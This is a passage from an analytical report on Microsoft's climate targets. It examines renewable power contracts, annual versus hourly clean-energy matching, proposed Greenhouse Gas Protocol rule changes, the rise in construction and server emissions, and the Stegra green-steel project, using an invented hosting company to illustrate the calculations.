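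Some research questions annual matching even when the contracts do add power. *On the means, costs, and system-level impacts of 24/7 carbon-free energy procurement* (2024) considers what it treats as the best case, a buyer that contracts only with renewable plants on its own grid. Annual matching still doesn't eliminate all of the buyer's emissions, because wind and sunshine don't follow the buyer's demand. Hourly matching is meant to address this problem.

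*Catalyzing System-level Decarbonization* (2025) examines a different remedy, carbon matching, which balances tons of carbon dioxide instead of megawatt-hours. Microsoft's electricity use in Asia produced an average of 0.57 tons of emissions per megawatt-hour in FY25, compared with 0.30 tons in North America. If a surplus North American contract covers a shortfall in Asia in the global total, the megawatt-hours therefore balance without the emissions balancing.

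Carbon matching is also difficult because someone has to estimate which plant's power a new wind farm replaces. It replaces power from whichever plant would otherwise have run, often one burning gas or coal, rather than the average power on its grid. A spare contract in North America could therefore avoid more than 0.30 tons per megawatt-hour, or much less if the local grid already has more solar power than it can use.

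### Testing the 40 gigawatts

In the August memo, Walsh cited agreements to add up to 40 gigawatts of renewable power. In their announcement six months earlier, Walsh and Nakagawa had said that Microsoft had signed more than 400 contracts across 26 countries since 2020, and that 19 gigawatts were online. The company expected the other 21 gigawatts to come online "over the next five years". That period ends in February 2031, nearly eight months after the end of Microsoft's target year for becoming carbon negative.

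Contracted capacity is easy to mistake for operating capacity. In February 2025, Trellis reported that Microsoft's agreements had already "added" 34 gigawatts to the grid, but that figure was the total under contract. A year later, little more than half that amount was operating.

Part of the remainder is also less definite than a contract with a named wind farm. Microsoft has a framework agreement with Brookfield for 10.5 gigawatts, to be delivered between 2026 and 2030. Such an agreement sets out how much the buyer intends to take and on what terms, and the parties settle on individual projects later. The deal covers about a quarter of Microsoft's portfolio and, since deliveries were not due to begin until 2026, apparently about half of the capacity still to be delivered. S&P Global found so little public information about it that it could not properly break down the portfolio by technology.

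Nakagawa and Walsh also wrote that Microsoft had "signed over 1.5 GW" of smaller solar projects, but the sustainability report describes agreements "enabling up to 1.5 GW". The first wording suggests a minimum and the second a maximum.

Forty gigawatts is also a measure of capacity, the most the plants could produce at one moment. Microsoft's electricity use averaged 4.2 gigawatts in FY25, but matching it takes much more capacity than that, because solar farms produce nothing at night and wind farms often run well below their maximum. If 19 gigawatts correspond to the 34.5 million megawatt-hours of FY25, then 40 gigawatts would produce about 73 million a year. This estimate is probably low, because some of the 19 gigawatts started up during or after FY25.

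| Microsoft's electricity use in FY30 | Million megawatt-hours |
|---|---|
| If it adds 7.2 million a year, as in FY25 | 73 |
| If it grows 24% a year, as in FY25 | 109 |
| *Estimated annual output of 40 gigawatts* | *73* |

On these assumptions, the full portfolio would just cover Microsoft's electricity use in FY30 if that use keeps growing by the same amount each year, and about two thirds of it if it keeps growing by the same percentage. Microsoft can sign more contracts, and the portfolio grew by 6 gigawatts in the year before the announcement. Reuters' *Microsoft to keep buying enough renewable energy* (2026) quotes the company as wanting to "maintain that 100%" as it grows. Given how long projects take to build, Microsoft will have to sign most of the contracts needed for FY30 within the next few years.

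S&P Global takes a more favorable view. In September 2026 it called Microsoft essentially level with Amazon as the largest corporate buyer of carbon-free electricity. It attributed the rise in Scope 2 emissions largely to the change in accounting and purchasing, and argued that the new approach could do more to clean up power grids than the certificates did if Microsoft "follows through on its investment commitments".

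Microsoft's tables support S&P Global's account of recent years. In FY24, direct renewable electricity was 78% of the total, so long-term contracts can't have supplied more than about 23 million megawatt-hours. In FY25 they supplied 34.5 million, an increase of at least 11 million, while electricity use grew by 7.2 million. The tenfold rise in Scope 2 emissions doesn't show this improvement.

The favorable view is less convincing about the future. S&P Global itself says about half the portfolio is still being planned, and expects fossil-fuel plants to be relied on for a long time in the meantime. Microsoft's report says giving up certificates "enables" it to develop more clean power, but without figures for the money involved, it is possible that Microsoft would have signed the same contracts anyway.

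### The rules may change before 2030

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is revising its 2015 guidance on Scope 2, including the rules that let Microsoft pool contracts across a country and a year. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) sets out the main proposals. A large company could count a contract only if the plant generated the power in the same hour the company used it and could plausibly deliver it to where the company used it. Where no residual rate exists, electricity not covered by a contract would count at a fossil-fuel emission rate instead of the grid average.

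Both changes would probably raise Microsoft's reported emissions. Contracts in Texas might no longer cover data centers in Virginia, which would push the North American figure above 1,232 tons. Much of the uncovered electricity in Asia would count at a higher rate. A proposed exemption for existing long-term contracts could reduce the increase, depending on how broadly the final text defines it.

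The consultation ran from October 2025 to January 2026 and drew nearly 1,100 responses. Only 22% of respondents, and 12% of businesses, strongly favored hourly matching, Trellis reports. Nonprofits and academics were split. Companies, industry groups and consultants made up 62% of respondents, so the result is better evidence of what companies would accept than of which rule would cut emissions most.

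The two sides disagree about how a company's purchases reduce emissions. One side wants as many buyers as possible and fears complicated rules would deter them. Mike Nolan of Schneider Electric, which advises companies on buying energy, argued in pv magazine's *Keeping the GHG Protocol an engine of corporate PPA growth* (2026) that most markets can't yet track hourly data and most companies lack the staff to use it. He made an exception for large technology companies, so his objection applies less to Microsoft. Google, which has similar resources, supports the stricter rules.

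The other side thinks a purchase helps only if it leads to new clean power where and when the buyer needs it. Some of these respondents wanted to limit claims to newer projects, which would make Microsoft's stated reason for dropping certificates a general rule. Gavin McCormick of WattTime, a nonprofit that works on grid emissions, told Trellis about a third option that he considers cheaper and more effective, in which companies could get credit for the emissions their investments avoid, even on coal-heavy grids where they have no operations.

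In July 2026 the protocol's standards board declined to choose one approach and asked for further work on several. GHG Protocol (2025) had expected final text on the main requirements by mid-2026. GHG Protocol is combining its corporate standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization, and now plans a consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and publication in the fourth quarter of 2028 (GHG Protocol, 2026).

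Other bodies are acting sooner. The Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for corporate climate goals, will require major electricity users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026). The initiative has left the matching itself optional for now.

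If the protocol keeps to its timetable, the new standard will be published about eight months before Microsoft's target year, FY30, begins in July 2029. Depending on how the standard is phased in, the same contracts could then produce a different Scope 2 total for that year than they would under today's rules.

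## Checking the goal of clean power in every hour

Microsoft adopted a goal of hourly matching in July 2021, years before the Greenhouse Gas Protocol proposed it as an accounting rule. The goal, called "100/100/0", is to match 100% of the company's electricity use, 100% of the time, with purchases of zero-carbon power by 2030. *Made to measure* (2021), the blog post announcing the goal, adds that the purchases must be on the same grids that supply the company's buildings. Microsoft (2021) registered the same pledge in a filing with the United Nations, with a time frame of 2021 to 2030.

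The goal covers the power Microsoft buys. Microsoft acknowledged in the blog post that its data centers would still draw the ordinary mix of power from their local grids. In a later sustainability report, it stated the goal more strongly, writing that its whole energy supply would "come from zero carbon resources".

The hourly goal is stricter than annual matching about when and where power is generated, but it allows more kinds of sources. Nuclear power and fossil-fuel plants that capture their carbon dioxide both count, though neither is renewable.

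### Why it is harder than annual matching

Suppose Larch, the invented hosting company, builds a much larger data center that draws a steady 100 megawatts (MW), or 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. It contracts for power from solar farms that produce 300 MW for eight hours a day, which also comes to 2,400 megawatt-hours. Larch has matched 100% of its electricity use over the day, and would do so over a year if every day were the same.

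In the eight sunny hours, however, Larch uses only 800 megawatt-hours, and its solar farms produce 1,600 more than that. In the other 16 hours it needs 1,600 megawatt-hours and the farms produce nothing, so it has matched a third of its electricity by the hourly method.

A battery can store the spare power for use at night. The table assumes the battery gives back 85% of the power it takes in.

| What Larch buys | Daily output as share of use | Hours covered |
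|---|---|---|
| 300 MW of solar | 100% | 8 of 24 |
| 300 MW of solar, 800 MWh battery | 100% | 16 of 24 |
| 335 MW of solar, 1,600 MWh battery | 112% | 24 of 24, in sunny weather |

The setup in the last row works only in sunny weather. If clouds halve the solar output for three days, Larch runs short by about 3,400 megawatt-hours. To cover that with batteries, Larch would have to add more than twice the storage in that row, and it might need the extra only a few times a year. The last few unmatched hours are therefore by far the most expensive to match.

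Google has a similar goal, which it calls a "moonshot", and reported using carbon-free energy about two-thirds of the time, according to the Bloomberg story *Microsoft May Abandon its Clean Energy Powered Data Centre Targets* (Marsh and Ford, 2026). Microsoft gives no company-wide hourly figure in its 2026 sustainability report, but its regional data suggest an upper limit. By the previous section's rough estimate, Microsoft used 37.0 million megawatt-hours in FY25, and long-term contracts in the same region as the demand didn't cover a little over 6 million of them. Even if every contracted plant had generated exactly when Microsoft needed the power, the contracts could have matched no more than about 84% of its use. In Asia the limit was about 35%. The real hourly figures for those contracts must be lower, because wind and solar output doesn't follow demand and each region contains many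 separate grids.

### What could fill the other hours

Combining wind with solar is the simplest step, because wind often blows at night. Nakagawa and Walsh describe a 437 MW contract in India that does this. But calm, dark weather can last for days, longer than most batteries can cover.

Microsoft has a long-term agreement with Powerex, an energy trading company, to supply a new data center in Washington state with hydro, solar and wind power matched to its demand every hour. Hydroelectric dams help with this because they can raise and lower their output on demand. This is the only data center with hourly matching that Microsoft describes in its 2026 report. Washington has unusually large rivers and dams, so Microsoft can't copy the arrangement everywhere.

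Nuclear plants run day and night, which suits a data center's steady demand, but they are slow to build. PV Tech's *Technical realities could ‘potentially undermine’ Microsoft’s 100% renewables boast* (2026) gives this as the reason to doubt that nuclear power will supply significant capacity. Restarting a closed reactor is quicker, but few are in good enough condition.

Geothermal plants, which use heat from underground, can also run around the clock. Microsoft's climate investment fund has backed Eavor Technologies, which completed the first working loop of a new type of geothermal system in Germany in 2025. The loop advances the technology but is far from enough to supply a fleet of data centers.

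Data centers can also shift work to times or places with clean power. Microsoft's researchers are studying, so far only in simulation, small data centers beside wind and solar farms, with AI work moving to wherever clean power is available. Some jobs, such as training an AI model, can wait or move, but chatbot users expect an immediate answer.

Waiting also leaves expensive equipment idle. If Larch ran at 150 MW during the eight sunny hours and 75 MW for the rest of the day, it would do the same amount of work and raise its hourly match from 33% to 50%. But it would need 50% more computing capacity, and half of the total would stand idle for 16 hours a day. Making the extra servers would add to its Scope 3 emissions.

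### Whether Microsoft has dropped the goal

Nine years before the deadline, Brian Janous, who then led Microsoft's energy work, told fDi Intelligence that the goal would be "really hard" to achieve without a clear plan within a few years. In May 2026, Marsh and Ford reported that Microsoft was considering delaying or abandoning the goal. Their unnamed sources said talks were continuing and the company had not made a final decision.

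The same people said that colleagues had always considered the goal a stretch. AI spending had tightened budgets in many divisions, including those working on the carbon footprint, and managers were examining financial commitments to clean energy more closely.

A Microsoft spokesperson said the company was still looking for ways to maintain its annual matching goal but did not comment on the hourly one, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft in talks to shelve 2030 clean energy target*, another copy of the Bloomberg story. iTnews' *Microsoft may shelve 2030 clean energy target* left out the word "annual", so its readers could easily think that Microsoft had defended the hourly goal. In a statement to GeekWire, Nakagawa reaffirmed the carbon negative goal but did not address hourly matching either. Callaway, in *Another tech climate pledge faces the ax*, called the company's response a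 "non-denial denial".

Microsoft's 2026 sustainability report, published two months later, doesn't mention 100/100/0 or any company-wide goal for hourly matching. The three steps toward becoming carbon negative in its fact sheet don't include hourly matching either. In their foreword, Smith and Nakagawa wrote that experience had kept the company "focused on outcomes rather than attached to any single pathway", which could be a way to prepare readers for a change. But leaving out a goal doesn't formally cancel it, and Microsoft does not appear to have announced a decision since.

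Microsoft has stopped promoting the goal and has declined to confirm it. Some headlines have gone further than this evidence. For example, *Microsoft's Clean Energy Reversal Collides with Virginia's Climate Goals* (Paullin, 2026) presents a reversal as fact.

Under current accounting rules, dropping the hourly matching goal would not by itself raise Microsoft's reported emissions, so the company could drop it and still say it is pursuing its carbon negative goal. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's proposed hourly rule could change that.

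### Data centers are growing faster than clean power

Marsh and Ford reported that Microsoft says it has been adding about a gigawatt (GW) of data center capacity every three months, or 4 GW a year. The company expects the remaining 21 GW of its contracted renewable power to come online over five years, or about 4.2 GW a year. The two rates are similar, but data centers can draw power at night, when solar farms produce none.

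If the new data centers ran at only half their capacity, each year's additions would use about 17.5 million megawatt-hours a year. Each year's new renewable plants would supply about 7.6 million megawatt-hours at the output estimated in the previous section. They would supply only 11 million even if they produced 30% of their maximum over the year, which is a fairly generous assumption for a portfolio with so much solar power.

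This comparison probably exaggerates the immediate gap. Microsoft's electricity use rose by 7.2 million megawatt-hours in FY25, much less than 17.5 million, and new buildings take time to fill with servers. Figures for FY26 and later will reflect the faster construction more fully.

New clean power takes years to build. Microsoft recently agreed with We Energies, a Wisconsin utility, on 1.2 GW of solar and battery projects, which should start coming online in December 2028. That is about two and a half years after news of the deal and only seven months before Microsoft's FY30 begins. New long-distance power lines often take longer. Callaway reported that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which monitors the continent's grids, was about to issue its highest level of warning over data centers, the third such alert in its history.

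The main deals for power that could run at night differ greatly in size and certainty.

| Project | Approximate size | Timing | Carbon-free at night? |
|---|---|---|---|
| We Energies solar and batteries, Wisconsin | 1.2 GW | From December 2028 | For as long as the batteries last |
| Crane nuclear restart, Pennsylvania | 0.835 GW | 2027, as planned in 2025 | Yes |
| Helion fusion plant, Washington state | 0.05 GW | 2028, as planned in 2023 | Yes, if it works |
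| Chevron gas plant, West Texas | 2.7 GW | Under construction in August 2026 | No |

The Crane Clean Energy Center is the former Three Mile Island Unit 1, a reactor that closed in 2019 for economic reasons. The 1979 accident happened at Unit 2. In 2024, Crane's owner, Constellation Energy, announced that it would restart the reactor in 2028 and sell the power to Microsoft for 20 years. In 2025, it moved the target up to 2027. Microsoft's 2026 report lists the contract but gives no date or size. If the plant runs 90% of the time, it will produce about 6.6 million megawatt-hours a year, slightly less than the growth in Microsoft's electricity use in FY25.

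Helion's contribution would be much smaller. In 2023 the company agreed to supply Microsoft with at least 50 MW of fusion power, about 1% of what Microsoft used in FY25. Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms, and nobody had sold electricity from fusion when Helion signed the contract. Microsoft says Helion is building the plant, but it also says fusion still faces "significant technical challenges", so a sensible plan for 2030 would not depend on Helion's power.

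The largest project in the table burns gas. In March 2026 Microsoft was in exclusive talks with Chevron and the investment firm Engine No. 1 about a gas-fired plant in Texas. Andersen (2026) reported in *Microsoft lättar på klimatkraven*, a Swedish news article, that by August Chevron was building gas generation in West Texas to supply a Microsoft data center directly, with enough output for more than two million households. At the usual American figure of 750,000 homes per gigawatt, that is about 2.7 GW.

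An efficient gas plant emits about 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. A 2.7 GW plant running at full power all year would emit about 9.5 million tons, nearly half of Microsoft's total reported emissions in FY25. Actual emissions would depend on how much the plant runs. Under annual matching, Microsoft could probably offset much of this power in its accounting with solar contracts elsewhere in Texas, but under hourly matching those contracts would not cover power used at night.

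Chevron's project may not be the only one. In its petition *Tell Microsoft to act like a climate leader*, Stand.earth claims that a single data center with its own gas supply could raise Microsoft's emissions by as much as 44%, citing a Fast Company article about a site in West Virginia. This is a worst-case figure used by a campaign group, but its scale is plausible given the Texas calculation.

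Gas is attractive because companies can build the plants quickly and run them at any hour. Some new plants will also replace dirtier coal. But investors need about 30 years to recover the cost of a gas plant (Fortune, 2026), so one that opens before 2030 may need to keep selling power into the late 2050s. By then Microsoft is supposed to have removed all its historical emissions from electricity use.

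### The case of Virginia

Virginia shows what the hourly goal would change. The state has the world's largest concentration of data centers, including Microsoft's site in Boydton. Virginia's Clean Economy Act of 2020 requires Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, to make its electricity carbon-free by 2045.

Annual matching lets Microsoft count solar power generated in Texas at noon toward Boydton's use at midnight. But when Boydton draws more electricity at night, power plants on its regional grid have to produce more, and many of them burn gas.

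The hourly goal would require Microsoft to find carbon-free power for those hours on the same grid. Virginia and Pennsylvania belong to the same regional grid, PJM, so the Crane reactor in Pennsylvania could cover part of Boydton's demand at night. In 2021 Microsoft announced an agreement with AEP Energy for up to 560 MW of new renewable power linked to the PJM market. But other Microsoft sites on that grid need clean power too, and the power lines would need enough capacity to carry it to Virginia.

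If Microsoft drops the goal, Virginia's law will still apply to Dominion, but Microsoft, one of the region's largest electricity users, will have less reason to pay voluntarily for clean power at night. That would make the state's target harder to reach, although nobody can say how many more or fewer gas plants would be built as a result.

### What hourly matching costs and what it achieves

*On the means, costs, and system-level impacts of 24/7 carbon-free energy procurement*, the 2024 study that found annual matching left some emissions in place, also modeled hourly matching for commercial and industrial buyers in four European countries. Matching 90% to 95% of a buyer's electricity by the hour cost only a little more than matching 100% over the year. Reaching 100% by the hour cost much more if the buyer could use only wind, solar and lithium-ion batteries, because the buyer, like Larch,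 would need huge batteries to cover a few days of low output. Adding storage that could supply power for much longer, or clean plants that run on demand, greatly reduced the extra cost.

In the model, hourly matching lowered emissions for both the buyer and the whole power system. It also created early demand for newer technologies, which could make them cheaper for everyone else. These results come from European grids, and modeled wind farms can come online faster than real ones. The results still suggest that Microsoft would do better to aim for 90% or 95% hourly matching than to keep a 100% goal it may miss or drop hourly matching altogether.

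Some critics of the proposed hourly rule would rather count avoided emissions, and Larch's solar farms show why the two sides disagree. The data center takes 1,600 megawatt-hours from the grid each night, and the solar farms send the same amount back each day. If gas plants that emit 0.4 tons per megawatt-hour adjust their output in response, Larch causes 640 tons of emissions at night and avoids 640 tons by day. Hourly matching would then cut emissions by almost nothing more. But if the grid already has more solar power than it can use at midday, Larch's spare power avoids no emissions, and nothing offsets the 640 tons from the night.

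Larch could instead spend the battery money on solar farms in a region that relies on coal, where 1,600 megawatt-hours of solar power might avoid more than 1,400 tons of carbon dioxide. This is the best argument for flexible rules, because a reduction has the same effect on the atmosphere wherever it happens.

But Larch could only estimate the savings, as with carbon matching. The approach also gives companies little reason to pay for batteries, geothermal plants or reactors near their own data centers, though growing grids will eventually need them. Marsh and Ford report that Microsoft expects to spend $190 billion this year, so the cost and paperwork of hourly matching, the other common objection to it, should matter little to the company.

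Microsoft once worked on both methods. Its 2021 blog post described hourly tracking at data centers in Sweden and the Netherlands, and a tool, first tested in Texas, that estimates how much carbon dioxide a renewable project avoids at a particular time and place. Microsoft could publish both results for each grid so readers can compare them.

### What customers are asking for

In an open letter that ClimateAction.Tech plans to send to Microsoft in January, the signatories request much of this information. They want Microsoft to move to hourly matching in each region and to publish the hourly gap between its carbon-free supply and its electricity use. They also want to know whether each new data center brings new clean power onto the grid or leads to new fossil-fuel plants. They ask Microsoft to stop new gas projects, naming Project Kilby, the Chevron development in Texas.

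Other demands go beyond electricity supply:

- a renewed commitment to the 2030 goals, with dated interim targets for absolute reductions;
- energy, water and carbon figures for AI services, with training separate from everyday use;
- energy and water use for every site, and the embodied carbon of new buildings and hardware;
- an assessment of each site's exposure to heat, flooding and water shortages.

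The signatories want a written answer within 60 days and a meeting with the responsible executives. They say environmental data already affects which technology they buy, but so few have signed so far that the letter puts little commercial pressure on Microsoft.

The letter also contains a mistake that weakens its own case. It says total emissions have risen 57% since 2020, which matches the FY25 figures, but it also says Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions have fallen by around 30%. That was true in FY24, when Microsoft still counted short-term certificates. By FY25, its Scope 1 and market-based Scope 2 emissions were about five times the 2020 level.

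Publishing hourly data would be much easier than meeting the 2030 goal, and Microsoft could do it even if it dropped the goal. To be useful, the data would have to include the data centers that Microsoft leases, as Stand.earth also demands. Otherwise the company could report a high score for the data centers it owns while much of its growth took place in leased ones.

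## Checking emissions from construction and computer hardware

Even if Microsoft matched its own data centers' electricity use with clean power every hour, most of its emissions would remain. Scope 3 made up 86% of its FY25 emissions. Eliminating all Scope 2 emissions, along with those from producing and delivering power plant fuel, would have reduced its total from 20.3 million tons to about 16.5 million.

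Microsoft's largest Scope 3 category is capital goods, the long-lived things a company buys, such as buildings and servers. Microsoft says they accounted for 45% of all its emissions in FY25. These emissions are embodied carbon, which comes from making, moving and installing buildings and equipment, although Microsoft counts most of the freight separately.

### The carbon in one data center

Suppose Larch, the invented hosting company, builds a data center and buys clean power for every hour it will run. The building still needs concrete and steel, and producing them emits carbon dioxide. To make cement, which binds concrete together, a plant heats limestone. The limestone gives off carbon dioxide as it breaks down, so even a kiln running on clean energy would emit it. Most mills that make steel from iron ore use coal to remove the oxygen, which also produces carbon dioxide. Concrete causes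 about 8% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions and steel about 7%, according to figures that Microsoft cites.

Then Larch fills the building with servers. Chip factories build circuits on silicon in hundreds of steps, using large amounts of electricity and some gases that warm the planet thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Larch's clean power contracts cover its own electricity use, not that of a chip factory in South Korea. Emissions from the factory's electricity count as the chipmaker's Scope 2 and as part of Larch's Scope 3. Microsoft says chips and hardware manufacturing cause a significant share of its Scope 3 emissions, and that much of that share comes from a fairly small number of suppliers in Asia.

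Transporting the equipment causes fewer emissions than making it. Microsoft's incoming freight caused 743,000 tons of emissions in FY25 after deductions for lower-carbon fuel certificates, less than a tenth of the figure for capital goods.

The building may last for decades, but Larch has to replace the servers every few years. If the building and each set of servers embody 10,000 tons of carbon apiece, and a set lasts five years, servers will account for 80% of the embodied carbon over 20 years.

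Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a company counts all the emissions from making a capital good in the year it acquires the good, rather than spreading them over the years of use. The reported figure therefore rises or falls as soon as construction speeds up or slows down. It also gives early warning of electricity demand, because servers bought late in one year use most of their electricity in later years.

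### How fast capital goods are growing

Capital goods emissions rose 44% in FY25, from 6.291 million to 9.044 million tons, after growing 5% the year before. The table shows them separately from the rest of Scope 3, using figures from Microsoft's fact sheet.

| Scope 3, management's criteria (million metric tons) | Capital goods | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY20 | 3.434 | 8.873 | 12.307 |
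| FY21 | 4.085 | 9.134 | 13.219 |
| FY22 | 4.785 | 8.423 | 13.208 |
| FY23 | 5.990 | 9.584 | 15.574 |
| FY24 | 6.291 | 9.521 | 15.812 |
| FY25 | 9.044 | 8.368 | 17.412 |

Capital goods emissions have grown to more than two and a half times their 2020 level, while the rest of Scope 3 has fallen by 6%. The rest would be 6% higher than in 2020 if Microsoft had not deducted renewable power for its customers' consoles and computers in FY25. Either way, capital goods account for nearly all the growth in Scope 3.

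Microsoft reports emissions from capital goods as a single number covering "server equipment and other long-term assets", so outsiders can't tell how much of the 2.75 million ton increase came from buildings and how much from servers.

Microsoft's reported emissions may also leave out those from making the concrete and steel in data centers it leases, an omission that would grow as it leases more. Microsoft marks the Scope 3 category for leased assets as "not relevant" because it already counts the fuel and electricity used at leased sites in Scopes 1 and 2. But those scopes don't include emissions from building materials, and the fact sheet doesn't explain where, if anywhere, Microsoft counts them.

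### How Microsoft estimates the figure

Microsoft combines several kinds of estimate to calculate the emissions from making the servers it buys. Nobody measures these emissions at the time of purchase, and each kind of estimate can be wrong in a different way.

When Microsoft bases an estimate on its spending with a supplier, a price rise can look like a rise in emissions. Suppose a company called Larch spends $10 million with a server maker that emits 100 tons per $1 million of revenue, so Larch records 1,000 tons. The next year, demand for AI lets the maker raise its prices by half, and Larch pays $15 million for the same number of servers. The maker's latest available report still shows the old rate, so Larch records 1,500 tons. Once the maker reports higher revenue and unchanged emissions, its rate drops to about 67 tons per $1 million and Larch's estimate returns to 1,000 tons.

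That error corrects itself, but another can persist because the maker's rate is an average for everything it sells. If an AI server costs ten times as much as an ordinary one but has only three times the embodied carbon, the average rate will overstate the emissions of a customer that buys mostly AI servers.

The estimate can also fall without any physical change. If the server maker buys cheap unbundled certificates, its reported emissions may drop, which would also lower Larch's reported Scope 3 emissions. Microsoft no longer counts such certificates for its own electricity, but its description of the capital goods method includes no similar limit for suppliers.

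For suppliers without usable data, Microsoft uses 2014 British industry averages, which can make a lower-carbon choice look worse. If a builder switches to low-carbon concrete that costs 10% more, the estimated emissions rise by 10%, because the same average is applied to each pound spent, whatever is in the concrete.

Since FY24, Microsoft has used life-cycle models to estimate emissions from servers. The models add up the emissions from producing each material and component, using industry databases that include one on chip manufacturing from the research center imec. Prices don't affect the result, which makes this the best of the methods for fast-changing AI hardware. But Microsoft models only some of its equipment and applies the results to the rest, so the estimate will be wrong if the newest servers differ much from the ones it modeled. Industry databases may also miss improvements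 at a particular factory.

Microsoft says it used supplier data to calculate 78% of its FY25 capital goods emissions. The share was 72% a year earlier, according to its *2025 CDP Corporate Questionnaire* (2025), filed with CDP, a nonprofit that collects companies' environmental data. The percentage doesn't measure accuracy, because a supplier's emissions per dollar also count as supplier data.

The filing also shows how much later revisions can change the figures.

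| Capital goods emissions (million metric tons) | FY20 | FY24 |
|---|---|---|
| In the 2025 CDP filing | 3.105 | 6.066 |
| In the 2026 fact sheet | 3.434 | 6.291 |
| Revision | +11% | +4% |

Microsoft attributes the changes to updated emission rates for its suppliers. It doesn't say whether it also recalculated the 2020 figure with the newer life-cycle models, so the baseline and the FY25 figure may have been calculated with different methods.

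These problems could have exaggerated or understated the 44% rise, but they probably don't explain most of it. The revisions are far smaller than 2.75 million tons, and Microsoft names data center construction as a main cause of its higher emissions. The increase is much more certain than its exact size.

### What the 2030 target requires

To cut its Scope 3 emissions by more than half from the 2020 level, Microsoft must get below about 6.15 million tons in FY30. From 17.412 million in FY25, that takes a cut of about 65%, or 19% a year for five years:

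17.412 million × 0.812⁵ ≈ 6.15 million

If Scope 3 emissions stayed level in FY26, which has already ended, Microsoft would have to cut them by 23% in each of the remaining four years. Since 2020, they have fallen only in FY22, by 11,000 tons, or less than 0.1%.

Emissions from capital goods alone now exceed the limit for all of Scope 3 by nearly half, so Microsoft would have to cut them by about a third even if it eliminated every other Scope 3 emission. If capital goods emissions returned to their 2020 level and the rest stayed the same, total Scope 3 emissions would be 11.8 million tons, almost twice the limit.

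On the CDP form, companies state what percentage of a target they have achieved. Microsoft entered a closely related target, to halve its total emissions across all three scopes by June 30, 2030, and reported progress of −46.74% for FY24. The number is negative because emissions had risen by 23.4%, while the target was a 50% cut. The same calculation with the FY25 figures gives about −115%, which means emissions have now risen by more than Microsoft planned to cut them.

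In the same filing, Microsoft says its promise to halve emissions is not a science-based target. The Science Based Targets initiative did approve the Scope 3 target Microsoft set in 2019, but that is an intensity target, which limits emissions relative to something else, such as revenue. A growing company can meet such a target while its emissions rise. If Microsoft later announces that it is on track for its approved Scope 3 target, that will therefore be little evidence that it is on track to halve emissions.

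Microsoft will almost certainly miss the Scope 3 part of its plan unless data center construction collapses. It could still become carbon negative by removing more carbon, but if Scope 3 emissions stayed at their FY25 level, it would have to remove about 11 million tons a year more than planned.

### Lower-carbon buildings

Microsoft's sustainability report describes many ways to reduce embodied carbon, but they are at very different stages.

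| Measure | Effect Microsoft reports | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Less embodied carbon in each data center design | 30% below its baseline design | Company-wide aim, with no deadline or average result |
| Multi-story data centers | 15–25% less embodied carbon than its standard design | In its portfolio, number not stated |
| Timber and steel or concrete frames | Up to 35% less structural embodied carbon | Pilot |
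| Concrete with slag or recycled glass | "Substantially" less embodied carbon | Field tests complete, pilots planned |
| Cement containing algae | 21% lower warming effect | Research |
| Steel from Stegra | Up to 95% lower emissions | Factory unfinished |

The 30% aim matters most because it covers every new design. But it applies to each building, so total emissions can still rise if Microsoft builds more, and it leaves out the servers. Even if Microsoft cut all its capital goods emissions by 30%, including those from servers, they would fall only to 6.3 million tons, which is still above the limit for all of Scope 3.

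The 35% reduction Microsoft reports for timber applies only to "structural" embodied carbon, meaning the carbon in the frame and other load-bearing parts. If those parts account for a fifth of a data center's embodied carbon, a 35% cut there lowers the total by 7%. Microsoft says its pilot "demonstrated" the reduction, but the study in its endnote compares framing systems for a different building, Bakers Place. The study may support the general case for timber, but it isn't a measurement of Microsoft's data centers.

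The tests of concrete are promising because they use existing materials. Microsoft and its suppliers Ozinga and Urban Mining Industries tested mixes that replace some of the cement with recycled glass or blast furnace slag, a by-product of ironmaking. Microsoft plans to try them in selected buildings, "with potential for broader integration over time". Microsoft has thus committed to very little, and much of the construction that will determine its FY30 emissions will start within the next few years. In the long term, steelmakers will also produce less slag as they replace coal-burning blast furnaces.

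In FY25 Microsoft also found more than 690 megawatts of unused power capacity in its existing data centers and assigned it to new computing work. At the company's recent pace of about a gigawatt of new capacity every three months, that equals roughly two months of construction. This saves concrete and steel, but the servers that use the recovered power still have to be manufactured.

### The steel plant in Sweden

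Stegra is building a plant in Boden, northern Sweden, that will use hydrogen instead of coal to remove oxygen from iron ore. The hydrogen will come from splitting water with electricity. Microsoft expects to receive nearly emissions-free steel and environmental certificates from Stegra over seven years.

The plant has run short of money. Stegra had aimed to start operations in 2027, but when it completed a €1.4 billion financing round in June 2026, it said the schedule was "under review", according to Argus Media. Two months earlier, its chief executive at the time, Henrik Henriksson, had said construction would take another 18 to 24 months and declined to give a date for production, TerraDaily reported.

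Stegra's June funding was not enough to finish its Boden plant. After Wallenberg Investments took control, a review by the board and outside advisers found that the work would cost much more than they had assumed in June, according to *Stegra seeks additional capital, appoints new ceo* (Haas, 2026). The company blamed inflation and the expense of speeding up construction after months of slow work. *Stegra needs at least $2 billion in additional financing to complete Boden plant*, a SteelOrbis article citing Bloomberg, reports that the company hopes to secure the money by mid-December. Stegra declined to confirm the amount.

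Omni's *Exledamot om Stegra*, a Swedish news summary, gives a higher estimate of about 30 billion kronor, twice what investors put in earlier this year. It attributes the figure to sources of the newspaper Dagens Industri. Anders Oscarsson, who left Stegra's board in August 2025, says the plant is about 65% built. *Sweden to review potential additional government support for Stegra* (Silva, 2026) reports that the Swedish government has hired the advisory firm Greenhill & Co to assess Stegra's finances, and that the review began on November 27.

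The contract is still one of Microsoft's better climate purchases. Like a power purchase agreement for an unbuilt wind farm, it offers future income to a plant that needs financing, so there is a good case that it leads to emissions cuts that wouldn't otherwise happen. If investors rescue the project, steel could arrive before FY30 begins in July 2029. But the buildings going up now can't use it, and Microsoft doesn't say how many tons it will receive.

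The steel certificates could let Microsoft claim the benefit of Swedish steel while a data center in Virginia uses ordinary steel. Management's criteria allow similar deductions for other purchases but contain no rule for steel certificates. It is worth checking whether Microsoft adds one before it reports on FY30.

### Cleaner power for suppliers

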